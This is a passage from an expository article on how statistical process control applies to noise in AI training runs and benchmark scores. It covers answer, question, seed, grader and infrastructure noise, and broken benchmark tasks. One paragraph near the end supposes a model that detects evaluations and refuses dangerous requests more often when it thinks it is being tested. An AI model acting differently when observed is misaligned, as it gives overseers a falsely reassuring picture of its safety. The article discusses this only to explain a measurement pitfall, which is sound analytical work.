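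The same formula can estimate how much of a change in score is real. In the coding team's example, the difference between two scores had a standard deviation of 2.1 points from chance alone. Suppose the team's usual recipe changes alter a model's true score by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 point. The best estimate of the real change behind a two-point fall is then a fall of about 0.4 points, and the team can calculate it without a significance test.

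### One filter for all these rules

Del Castillo, Pan and Colosimo (2003), in *A unifying view of some process adjustment methods*, showed that Grubbs's rule and several other methods of adjustment are cases of one Bayesian procedure, based on the Kalman filter. Bayesian methods start from a prior belief and revise it as evidence arrives. The Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of where the process is, along with a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. For the processes described here, it repeats three steps:

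1. Before each result, add the drift variance to the uncertainty.
2. When the result arrives, calculate the gain by dividing the uncertainty by the sum of the uncertainty and the measurement variance. This is the shrinkage formula again.
3. Correct that fraction of the error, and reduce the uncertainty by the same fraction.

The table shows the gains that these steps produce for four processes, each with a measurement variance of 4.

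| Process | 1st result | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift, known to be on target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No drift, offset with prior variance 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0 |
| No drift, offset completely unknown | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Drift variance 1, starting level completely unknown | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The first row is Deming's advice to leave the funnel alone, and the third is Grubbs's rule. In the last row, the process keeps moving, so the gain never falls to zero and new results are still needed, however many old ones there are.

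### Adjustment costs

The discussion so far has assumed that adjustments are free. Turning a valve costs almost nothing if an operator has to be there anyway, but other adjustments mean stopping a machine or changing a tool. Box, Jenkins and Macgregor (1974), in *Some Recent Advances in Forecasting and Control*, considered a process where both adjusting and being off target cost money. In a standard version of this problem, each adjustment has a fixed cost, and the cost of being off target grows with the square of the deviation. The best policy is to update the forecast after every result but adjust only when it leaves a band around the target, by enough to bring the forecast back to the target.

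The best width for the band depends on how the loss from an adjustment compares with the loss from missing the target. If one adjustment in the worked example causes as much loss as missing the target by 10 units in one run, that loss is 100 in units of squared error. With a band of L units on each side, a forecast that wanders with variance 1 per run takes about L² runs to reach the edge. Adjustments therefore add about 100/L² to the average loss per run, and letting the forecast wander adds about L²/6. The total is smallest when L⁴ = 600, so the band extends about 5 units either side of the target and the operator adjusts about once in 25 runs. The best band would be twice as wide if an adjustment caused 16 times as much loss.

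In this example, control limits set at three standard deviations of the measurement error would be 6 units from the target. An observer might think the operator was following Deming's rule, because the operator would adjust only occasionally. Box, Jenkins and MacGregor pointed out that the band resembles a control chart but has a very different justification. The operator using the band already believes the process is off target, but by too little to be worth the cost of fixing. If adjustments became cheaper, the band would narrow, even though the evidence was no stronger.

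Box wrote that bands are usually much narrower than control limits. For the metallic coating, he described a band that reduced adjustments to one in 14 readings and increased the average squared miss by about 18%.

If a lab has to run trials before it changes a training recipe, each adjustment takes a lot of time and compute. That is a reason to adjust only when scores fall outside a wide band, even if the lab's models do drift between runs.

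### Control charts as a way to find causes

Donald Wheeler, a statistician who writes about control charts, defends them as a way to find causes. Wheeler (2023) regarded the chart as part of a broad approach to analysing observations, and complained in *Can We Adjust Our Way to Quality?* that many articles and some textbooks present it as a manual way to keep a process on target. In the second part of the article, he accepted that adjustments can reduce variation when they respond to real changes, and that automatic control can reduce the effect of disturbances that are too expensive to remove.

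In *The Secret of Process Adjustment*, Wheeler described a factory laboratory whose director recalibrated an instrument every day against a known standard, as the manufacturer recommended. Wheeler claimed in the subtitle that unneeded adjustments always make things worse. A reader, Bill Sproat, commented that his company had also recalibrated an instrument on a fixed schedule until it switched to measuring a standard weekly and charting the readings. The instrument held its calibration for much longer than the company had expected. When the chart did give a signal, the staff often found that the instrument was dirty or the standard was damaged, and recalibrating would have covered up either fault.

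However, if the aim is to keep a drifting process near its target, waiting for a signal lets it stray further than necessary. Suppose the operator in the worked example could see the true level exactly and moved it back to the target whenever it got 6 units away. The average squared distance from the target would still be about 6, compared with 2.56 for someone who corrected for 39% of each noisy result's deviation from the target. This comparison leaves out the cost of adjusting and the benefit of any cause the operator finds while investigating a signal.

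MacGregor shared some of Wheeler's concern. In a 1988 remark that Vander Wiel and colleagues quote, he compared automatic control to "bandaids that hide things" when the process itself needs improving. The feedback rule at the resin plant did hide changes in the process. If the underlying viscosity shifted permanently by 10.9 units, the rule would cancel about three-quarters of that, and the staff would see a change of only 2.8 units.

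The plant therefore used feedback and a control chart together. The staff tracked the variation in viscosity that remained after adjustment on a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations so that a lasting shift becomes visible. One signal led them to a faulty valve that left catalyst in the feed line. Many others coincided with changes in temperature, and an engineering study confirmed that poor heat transfer sometimes limited the reaction. The plant reprogrammed its temperature control, which reduced the variation further, and began rebuilding its heat-exchange system.

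Vander Wiel and colleagues give two requirements for adjusting a process in this way. Past results must help predict future ones, and the process must have something that can be adjusted with a predictable effect. An AI lab would meet the first requirement if its models drifted from one training run to the next.

The second requirement can be hard to meet even in a factory. The rule of thumb at the resin plant was that an extra gallon of catalyst raised the viscosity by 0.75 units, but the researchers settled on 1.5. If their estimate was right, an operator who used the rule of thumb to cancel a whole error would have corrected twice as much as intended, which is a gain of 2, and at that gain the variance grows without limit.

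## How evaluation noise differs from factory noise

A marble that stops 5 cm to the right of the target is 5 cm off, give or take a small error in reading the ruler. But a model that scores 69% may be no worse than one that scores 71%, because much of the variation in scores comes from the test and not from the model. The choice of questions, the model's answers, the training run, the checkpoint, the grader and the computers that run the test can all change a score, and only some of these reflect the model itself.

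### Question noise and answer noise

Question noise arises because an evaluation has a limited number of questions, and another set of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different score. Answer noise arises because the software usually picks each word of an answer at random, according to probabilities the language model assigns, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

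Write pᵢ for the chance that the model solves question i, and P for the average of these chances over all the questions. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the variance of a single result splits into two parts:

P(1 − P) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first part is question noise and the second is answer noise. The standard error of a score on N questions is

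√(P(1 − P)/N).

If the lab collects K answers to every question and averages them, only the second part shrinks:

√((question variance + answer variance/K)/N).

Suppose the coding team's test has 500 problems. The model always solves 275 of them, never solves 75, and solves the other 150 half the time, so its average score is 70%. The question variance is 0.135 and the answer variance is 0.075, which add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With one answer to each problem, the standard error is 2.05 points. Question noise alone would give 1.64 points and answer noise alone 1.22. With ten answers to each problem, answer noise would fall to 0.39 points, but the total standard error would still be 1.69.

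Answer noise is easy to measure, because anyone with access to a model can run the same test again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, did this for coding agents, models that work in many steps, running commands and reading the results. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which the agent has to fix a reported fault in a real software project and automatic checks judge the fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands) and two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

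Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% with one scaffold, but single runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The formula gives a total standard error of 1.9 points for a score of 23.9% on 500 tasks, so answer noise was roughly half of the total variance in this case.

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable word, so ten runs should in theory be identical. In practice, the scatter was still 1.8 points for the same model and scaffold. Bjarnason and colleagues attributed this to rounding differences in parallel computation and to the way servers group requests. They found that two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text. One changed word can lead to a different command, which returns a different result,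 and the attempts then become less and less alike.

Scores usually move less on tests that ask for a single answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, gives the standard deviation over three runs, averaged across 14 models. It was 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-language models, also reports three runs per test. Almost 90% of its results varied by less than a point, but one model's standard deviation reached 4.2 points on one test. Scores varied least on the larger tests, as the formula predicts.

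### Comparing two models on the same questions

A lab that wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one can do better than set two standard errors side by side. If both models answer the same questions, a hard set lowers both scores, and the difference between them is less noisy than either formula suggests. For models A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov, is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

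In the coding team's example, if two models are tested on different sets of 500 problems, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation from chance of 2.05 × √2, or 2.9 points. If both models answer the same 500 problems, and each problem is as hard for one model as for the other, question noise cancels completely and the standard deviation falls to 1.22 × √2, or 1.73 points. Collecting ten answers per problem from each model would reduce it to 0.55 points.

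Real models are less alike than that. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025), a researcher at Meta, compared every available pair of models on many evaluations, more than 100,000 pairs in all. For many evaluations, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, the coding team's two-point fall is about one standard error. Wang also found that once models share the same questions, answer noise is usually larger than the remaining question noise, so averaging is worthwhile because it removes the larger part.

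HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions, shows how much the two methods can achieve together. The table gives Wang's figures for typical pairs of models that solve about half the questions. The last column gives the smallest difference that is significant at the conventional 5% level.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
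| Different questions, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Neither method helps much alone, because each reduces only one kind of noise. The gain can be larger for two versions of one model. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and found that the paired question noise on SWE-bench Verified was only about a sixth of the answer noise. The gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

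All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers. Whether answer noise or question noise is larger depends on the settings. On one code-reasoning test, answer noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2.

### Seed noise and checkpoint noise

Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce two different models. Seed noise is the variation between them. It is the source of noise most like the marble's scatter, because the models themselves differ.

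Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 small models of about a billion weights each. Ten differed only in their random starting values and ten only in the order of the data. Training many models is too expensive at larger sizes, so as a substitute they measured how much scores changed from one checkpoint to the next near the end of a run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of billion-weight models, scores on a set of school science questions spanned 1.7 points, although the model was hardly improving by then.

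One study measured a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores divided by their mean. Across benchmarks, this measure accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from starting values, 86% in noise from data order, and 95% in checkpoint noise over a whole run. If a benchmark's scores vary a lot at the end of one run, they are therefore likely to vary a lot between runs too. But these correlations do not show that the two kinds of noise are equally large, so a lab that needs to know how much scores vary between runs still has to train more than once.

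The developers of Olmo 3 used the same method to choose their tests. They examined the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model, switched from samples of 1,000 questions to full sets where they could, and dropped some tests. According to *Olmo 3*, models taking one yes-or-no test tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no. Small changes in the weights can similarly shift answers on multiple-choice tests whose wrong options are nearly as plausible as the right one. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compared eight seeds of a small model and traced the high seed noise of three multiple-choice tests to such close options.

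Seed noise can also be much larger than any of these figures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained existing models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks comparing data sets and recipes. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

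Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error, which they give as ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions. They seem to be comparing that margin with the 7.7-point range across their three runs. If the margin is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds, 4.4 points, is about two and a half times as large. But three runs are too few to establish either ratio, since their 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

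The three scores also don't look like ordinary scatter, because two runs agreed closely and one went wrong. In the bad run, the score on logic questions fell by about 20 points, and the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Occasional failures like this are harder to deal with than bell-shaped noise, because a lab can train several good models before one fails. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, both more than they could run.

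Other researchers have tested a single checkpoint repeatedly to separate training noise from measurement noise, with conflicting results. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, re-testing a checkpoint moved its score by at most 0.51 points, whereas the standard deviation between training seeds was 12–43% of the mean. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues found nearly the reverse in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), when they sorted maths problems by whether a small model could solve them. Different training seeds gave different lists of hard problems, but sampling new answers from one unchanged model reproduced about 81% of that disagreement.

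A lab therefore can't use a general figure to determine how much of its scatter is real, but the coding team can calculate the share for its own chart. The chart had a standard deviation of 1.48 points between runs of one recipe, which is a variance of 2.19. Answer noise contributes 1.22² = 1.5, so about two-thirds of the variance is unrelated to the models themselves. The remaining 0.69 is seed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.83 points.

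### Graders and computers

Automatic checks can mark a program, but essays, advice and conversation need a judge, often another language model, whose marks also vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models marked the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. The judges' own randomness accounted for 44.7% of the variance in the marks. Newer judges may vary less, and averaging repeated marks reduces this part of the error either way.

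Averaging does not help if a judge consistently favours one model's style. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separated the two problems using 350,000 marks from nine judges. If σ² is the variance of the models' true quality and τ² is the variance that comes from a judge's particular preferences among models, then the share of variance that reflects true quality, with one judge and unlimited questions, is

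σ²/(σ² + τ²).

This formula does not include the number of questions, so adding questions cannot raise the limit. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the limit was 0.60 for the full panel and about 0.80 for the six current judges in it. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one separately, the limit rose to 0.986. But with this method, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A lab can cancel this bias by presenting every pair in both orders.

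The computers matter most for agents, which run programs as part of the test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, did not match the public leaderboard. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how Anthropic's engineers ran one model under six resource settings. The strictest stopped any task that exceeded the recommended memory or processing power, and the loosest had no cap. The model scored 6 points higher without a cap than under the strictest setting.

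With up to three times the recommended resources, the score stayed within the noise, even though system failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, system failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the extra resources made the test easier by letting the agent use methods that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic also reports that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, but did not measure this.

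Changing the scaffold can affect scores even more. According to the research group Epoch AI, it made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

In Deming's terms, a new memory limit or scaffold is a special cause that affects the measurement. It could produce a genuine signal on the coding team's chart even though the model hasn't changed. Editing the training recipe in response would be fixing the wrong thing, like resetting a machine because its gauge is dirty.

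### The dispute over the right yardstick

Researchers disagree about which of these variations a lab should use to judge a difference in scores. Heineman and colleagues use the variation between checkpoints, which requires no extra training. Wang objects that every checkpoint answers the same questions, so this variation excludes question noise.

Wang's example is a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If both models always give the same answers, repeating the test shows no variation. But the number of right answers in a fresh sample of 100 questions has a standard deviation of 5, so B's lead could easily disappear. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test for models that work with images and video, makes the same point. It reports standard deviations below 0.5 points over three seeds but warns against using them to compare models,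 because question sampling is the main source of uncertainty.

The objection has limits. Wang accepts that the training curve is a valid guide when answer noise is much larger than question noise, and Wang's own measurements suggest that this is common for paired models. Reveron-Fonseca (2026) makes a related point in *Memory or a Clock?*, a study of small game-playing agents. Differences in difficulty that affect every agent add uncertainty to claims about new levels, but they cancel when the agents being compared all play the same levels. One agent's tendency to do well on particular levels does not cancel, and Wang's two models differ in this way.

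Which noise matters depends on what the lab wants to know. To learn whether its training process has changed, the lab should compare the new score with earlier scores on the same questions, and the relevant noise is the variation in scores between runs of the same recipe. Question noise matters when the lab wants to claim that the new model is better at programming in general, beyond these 500 problems.

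A test for one kind of noise cannot replace a test for the other. Someone who compared the Greek models that scored 76.2 and 68.7 question by question would very probably find a significant difference, because one model really was worse. But the recipe could not explain that difference, since it was the same for both. Measuring checkpoint noise would not have helped either, because the variation among the last 30 checkpoints of a good run doesn't show that another run can go wrong.

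### What a lab can do that a factory cannot

The funnel's operator gets one landing point per drop and cannot repeat a drop exactly, but a lab can test the same model many times because testing does not change it. If the coding team doubts a score of 69, it can collect nine more answers to every problem and reduce the answer noise from 1.22 points to 0.39 without changing the recipe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the Olmo 3 team did this with LiveCodeBench, a programming test that was noisy but cheap to run. Averaging over ten runs reduced the standard deviation of its score to 0.29 points.

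Collecting more answers takes computing time. During the development of the smaller Olmo 3 model, evaluation took 10–20% of the computing budget, according to *Olmo 3*. Each further reduction in noise also takes more answers, because halving the remaining answer noise always requires four times as many. Still, a second test usually takes far less computing time than a second training run.

Better measurement also means the team should treat more of an observed difference as real. In the shrinkage example, the best estimate of the real change behind a two-point fall was 0.4 points. If the fall is still two points when each model answers every problem ten times, the estimate rises to about 0.7. Seed noise is still there, so the estimate doesn't rise further.

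The lab is at a disadvantage compared with a factory that inspects fresh parts every day, because it uses the same questions every time. If the 500 problems happen to suit its models, every score is too high by about the same amount. A control chart will not show this error, because the centre line is too high as well and the points scatter around it as usual. In the example, the typical size of this fixed error is 1.64 points, which is larger than the standard deviation on the chart.

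A factory can have the same problem with a gauge that always reads high, but it can check the gauge against a standard of known size. A lab has no reference model of known ability, but it can estimate the likely size of the error from the spread of results across questions, or test its model on a second set of questions. The fixed error mostly cancels when the lab compares two similar models, but remains when it compares one model with a fixed threshold. A judge with consistent preferences causes the same kind of error.

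### When the scatter is only measurement error

Full correction, which doubled the variance in the funnel experiment, has a different effect when the scatter is only in the measurement.

Suppose that every run of a recipe gives a model of exactly the same quality, right on target, and that the scores vary only because of measurement error, with variance s². If the lab leaves the recipe alone, the models' true quality has a variance of zero. Now suppose the lab corrects the whole of each apparent miss. Write m for a model's true distance from the target and e for the error in measuring it:

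mₖ₊₁ = mₖ − (mₖ + eₖ) = −eₖ.

Every model after the first is off target by the size of the last measurement error, and the variance of true quality has risen from zero to s². The next score is mₖ₊₁ + eₖ₊₁ = eₖ₊₁ − eₖ, as for a marble under rule 2, so the two records look alike. But adjustment only increased the scatter the marbles already had, whereas it caused all the variation in the models' true quality, which would have stayed the same if the lab had ignored the scores.

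With a gain of g, the variance of the models' true quality settles at gs²/(2 − g), the same as the variance of the funnel's position. The adjustments add as much variance to the models as to the marbles, but all of the models' variance comes from the adjustments.

Most labs will have some of each kind of scatter. If seed noise has variance r², the next model's true quality under full correction includes its own seed noise, the last model's seed noise with the sign reversed, and the last measurement error with the sign reversed. Its variance is

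2r² + s².

The coding team has r² = 0.69 and s² = 1.5. In the table, true quality means the average score a model would get over endless repeats of the same 500 problems, and standard deviations are in points.

| Response to each score | Scores | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48 | 0.83 |
| Gain of a quarter | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Full correction | 2.09 | 1.70 |
| Full correction, with ten answers per problem | 1.30 | 1.24 |

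Full correction widens the scatter of the scores by 41%, as it did with the funnel, but it doubles the scatter of the models themselves, so a team that judged the harm from its chart of scores would underestimate it. In the last row, averaging has removed most of the measurement error, so the scores are steadier than those of the team that did nothing. The models are still worse than if the team had left the recipe alone, because it keeps adjusting the recipe in response to seed noise.

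These figures leave out the further variance that imprecise changes to the recipe would add.

The fixed error from the questions also pulls the models off target. If it raises every score by q, a lab that keeps adjusting until its scores average on target ends up with models whose true quality averages q below target. This happens at any gain above zero, and a smaller gain only makes it happen more slowly.

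### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Noise makes a score vary around some central value. Bias makes that central value wrong, and more measurement only estimates the wrong value more precisely. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models that mark essays, describes this effect in repeated marking, where "replication sharpens a biased estimate."

Broken tasks are a common source of bias. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, the models' attempts and the checks that graded them. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated each flagged task, and this review counted 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the 731 public tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each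 flagged task, which gave a count of 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the test.

Some of the faults lower scores, because a correct program may fail if the checks require details the instructions never mentioned or if the instructions are misleading. Other tasks have checks so weak that an incomplete program passes. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. The top score would then include some passes that are poor evidence of ability, and nobody can tell from the score how many.

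A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks has a standard error of only 1.5 points. That figure describes how much the score might vary on other tasks of the same kind, with the same kinds of faults. It doesn't show whether the tasks measure programming ability. OpenAI had earlier found faults in SWE-bench Verified too, along with contamination, meaning that test material was in the models' training data. Bjarnason and colleagues' measurements of answer noise on that test still hold, because they measure how much scores vary, even if the average is wrong.

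A model that detects when it is being tested can cause a similar error. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when the wording or setting suggests an evaluation, but 90% when the same requests come from ordinary users. Running the evaluation a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of 99%, and a control chart would look stable. A paired comparison with the previous model would cancel the error only if that model detected the test equally often.

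A change of recipe could also alter how often the model detects that it is being tested. The score might then rise well beyond the control limits while the model's behaviour towards real users stayed the same. The rise would be a real signal, because the model had changed, but a lab that mistook it for an improvement in safety would keep a recipe that had only made the model better at detecting tests. Repeating the same evaluation would not reveal the mistake. The lab would have to compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in ordinary use, or make the test harder to tell apart from ordinary use.

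## Whether successive training runs form a stable process

The coding team's chart shows eleven runs of one unchanged recipe. Few labs would have reason to do this with a large model. A factory repeats a recipe thousands of times because it sells what the recipe makes, but a lab has little use for a second copy of a model, so it normally changes the recipe before training again.

In Shewhart's terms, each change to the training recipe is a special cause, even though the lab made it on purpose. Control limits calculated from five different recipes would reflect differences between the recipes as well as chance variation, and they would not predict the score of a sixth. A series of new recipes therefore fails the first condition of Deming's rule, that the process be stable.

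Factories that make small batches of many products have a similar problem. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) describes the usual solution, a short-run control chart. Staff subtract each product's target value from its measurements and plot all the differences on one chart. If some products vary more than others, staff also divide each difference by the standard deviation for that group of products.

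A lab could copy this by subtracting a predicted score from each model's actual score. But the predicted score is a guess, unlike a part's target, which comes from its design, so the plotted difference would include the prediction error. Noise also changes with the score. On 500 problems, the standard error is 2.05 points for a model that scores 70% and 0.97 for one that scores 95%. Seed noise may change with the recipe too, and a lab can't calculate that in advance.

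*The Moving Target* (2026) examines a related problem in four families of open chat models. It compares the average of 40 score changes between successive releases with the averages from 5,000 simulated sets of scores in which successive releases did not really differ. This comparison can show that scores changed by more than chance would explain, but not why, because the releases were not controlled variants of each other.

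### The part of a score that the recipe did not cause

A defender of Deming's rule could reply that the rule still applies to the luck in each score. Write R for the average score that a recipe would produce over many runs, and e for the chance error in one run and its evaluation. The change in score between two runs is then

yₖ₊₁ − yₖ = (Rₖ₊₁ − Rₖ) + (eₖ₊₁ − eₖ).

The recipe change caused the first difference. The second difference behaves like common-cause variation even though the recipe changed, and a team that edits its next recipe to compensate for it is tampering, like moving the funnel in Deming's experiment.

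This argument is right if the team knows what its planned changes will do. Suppose a change is certain to raise the average score from 70 to 73, and the new model scores 71. The two-point shortfall is entirely due to luck. If the team adds something to the next recipe to recover those points, it is following rule 2 of the funnel experiment, and the variance around the planned path doubles even though the target is moving.

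However, a lab trains a model partly to find out what a change does. If the effect is uncertain, some of the two-point shortfall may come from the recipe and will recur in every later run that keeps the change. The drift model therefore applies again, and the best response is to treat a fraction of the shortfall as lasting.

The fraction of the difference that the team should react to depends on how well it predicts the effects of its changes. Its scores on repeated runs of one recipe have a variance of 2.19. If the effects of its changes differ from its predictions with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best long-run fraction is about a half. If the standard deviation is a quarter of a point, the best fraction is about 0.16. The defender is right that the team shouldn't react to the whole difference, but ignoring it is best only when the team already knows what its changes do.

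### Too few runs for a control chart

To choose the right fraction, a lab needs to know how much its scores vary by luck, and that takes repeated runs. Detecting a real shift takes even more runs. The average wait for a signal is one divided by the chance of a signal at each point. *Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) extends this standard result to more general charts. For a stable, normally distributed process with limits at three standard deviations, the average wait for a false alarm is 1/0.0027, or 370 points. If the mean then rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away, so about 2.3% of results fall beyond it and the average wait is 44 points.

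| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shift in the coding team's score | Chance of a signal per run | Average runs until a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27% | 370 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 points | 0.6% | 155 |
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.3% | 44 |
| 2 | 3.0 points | 16% | 6 |
| 3 | 4.4 points | 50% | 2 |

These figures apply to independent results. If results can depend on each other in any way, Nguyen and Wang could guarantee an average of only about 186 points before a false alarm.

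A lab that trained four large models a year would wait 11 years, on average, for the chart to detect a shift of 1.5 points, and would have a 9% chance of detecting it within the first year. It would have a 94% chance of detecting a 4.4-point shift within a year, but the team would probably notice a shift that large without a chart. A cumulative sum chart with the same false-alarm rate would detect the 1.5-point shift in about ten runs, which would still take two and a half years. The lab would have changed its recipe many times by then.

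The chart also needs many observations before it can start. Chang and Ghafariasl give a standard guideline of 100 to 125, and Zwetsloot and colleagues say that a chart generally needs "impractically large" samples to reach its theoretical performance. The coding team's ten scores give a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 2.7 points for the standard deviation. If the true value were 2.7, the team's limits would produce a false alarm about once every ten runs. Self-starting charts begin after a few results and update their limits as more arrive, but Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that they rely on strict assumptions that may be impossible to verify.

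A lab can fill part of this gap by training one baseline recipe several times with different seeds. These seed replicates show how much scores vary when nothing but the seed has changed, and their average is a steadier point of comparison. When the coding team compares a new score with one earlier score, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.09 points from luck alone. Comparing the new score with the average of ten baseline runs reduces this to 1.55. More baseline runs would barely reduce it further, because the new run's own luck contributes 1.48. In the shrinkage example, using the ten-run average would raise the best estimate of the real change behind a two-point fall from 0.4 points to 0.6.

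Replicates can understate the scatter between successive runs. A lab that trains ten replicates in one week uses the same software, hardware and copy of the data for all of them, and any of these may change before the next large run. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that standard charts can give many misleading signals when variation has two or more components, as it does here. If the lab can replicate only a small model, it still has to guess how much a large one would vary.

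### Holding a target and climbing

The second and third conditions are that the process is already on target and that the aim is to keep it there. Some of a lab's measurements meet both conditions. For example, a lab may be happy with the average length of its model's answers and want the next model to match it. If the team edited the training recipe after every small change in length, it would be acting much like the funnel's operator.

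Ability scores are different because the lab wants to raise them. If the coding team leaves its recipe alone, its models will keep averaging 70%. The lab has to search for a better recipe with only noisy scores to guide it.

Mathematicians showed in the 1950s that reacting to noise can work in such a search. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered a process whose average result rises with some setting x. They wanted to find the x at which the average equals a target T. After each result y, their method changes the setting by a multiple of the miss:

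xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − aₙ(yₙ − T).

Robbins and Monro proved that x converges on the right setting under two main conditions on the multipliers a. The multipliers must add up to infinity, so that the corrections can cover any distance. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise has a limited total effect. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets both conditions, and Grubbs's rule for setting up a machine uses these same fractions. A constant multiplier fails the second condition, so x never settles.

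Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz (1952), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function*, adapted the method to finding the highest point of a curve. The experimenter tries one setting a distance c above the current one and another the same distance below it, and then moves in the direction of the better result:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(y₊ − y₋)/(2cₙ).

Here y₊ and y₋ are the results at the higher and lower settings. Both a and c shrink over time. Many moves go the wrong way, but the setting still converges on the best one because the errors tend to cancel out while the effect of the curve's slope adds up.

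Suppose the coding team applies this to the share of program code in its training data. The average score is 72 − x², where x is the distance from the best share in suitably chosen units. The team starts one unit away from the best share, where the average score is 71. It trains one model half a unit above its current setting and another half a unit below. The true averages differ by two points, but the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 2.09 points, so the worse model will score higher in about one pair in six.

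For this curve, c can stay at half a unit. If the team sets aₙ to 1/(2n), the remaining distance from the best setting after n pairs is the average of n independent errors, and the expected loss is about 1.1/n points. The team would expect to be 1.1 points below the best score after one pair, slightly worse than where it started, and 0.11 points below after ten. Ten pairs require 20 training runs to tune one setting, and the choice of aₙ assumes that the team already knows how sharply the curve bends.

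Training itself works in much the same way, because the software adjusts the weights after every batch even though each batch is a noisy guide. Engineers usually make the adjustments smaller towards the end of the run. If the software adjusted the weights only after a statistically significant signal, it would throw away most of the information in the batches. It can respond to every batch because a run has many thousands of steps and each uses a tiny fraction of the total compute.

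Large training runs are too slow and expensive for a lab to take many steps. At four runs a year, the 20 runs in the example would take five years. By then the lab would probably be training a different size of model on different data, and the best share of code might have changed. Shrinking steps follow a moving optimum poorly because the later ones are too small to catch up. A lab can take many more steps with small models, but it must then check that the setting it finds also suits the large model.

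### Evolutionary operation

In *Evolutionary Operation* (1957), George Box proposed a way to improve a factory process during normal production. Operators vary two or three settings slightly around their usual values, following a fixed plan. With two settings, such as temperature and pressure, each cycle tests the usual settings and the four combinations of slightly high and slightly low values. The changes are small enough that the plant can still sell every batch. The operators repeat the cycle until they can distinguish one setting's effect from the noise, then move the usual settings in the direction that improves the result and start again.

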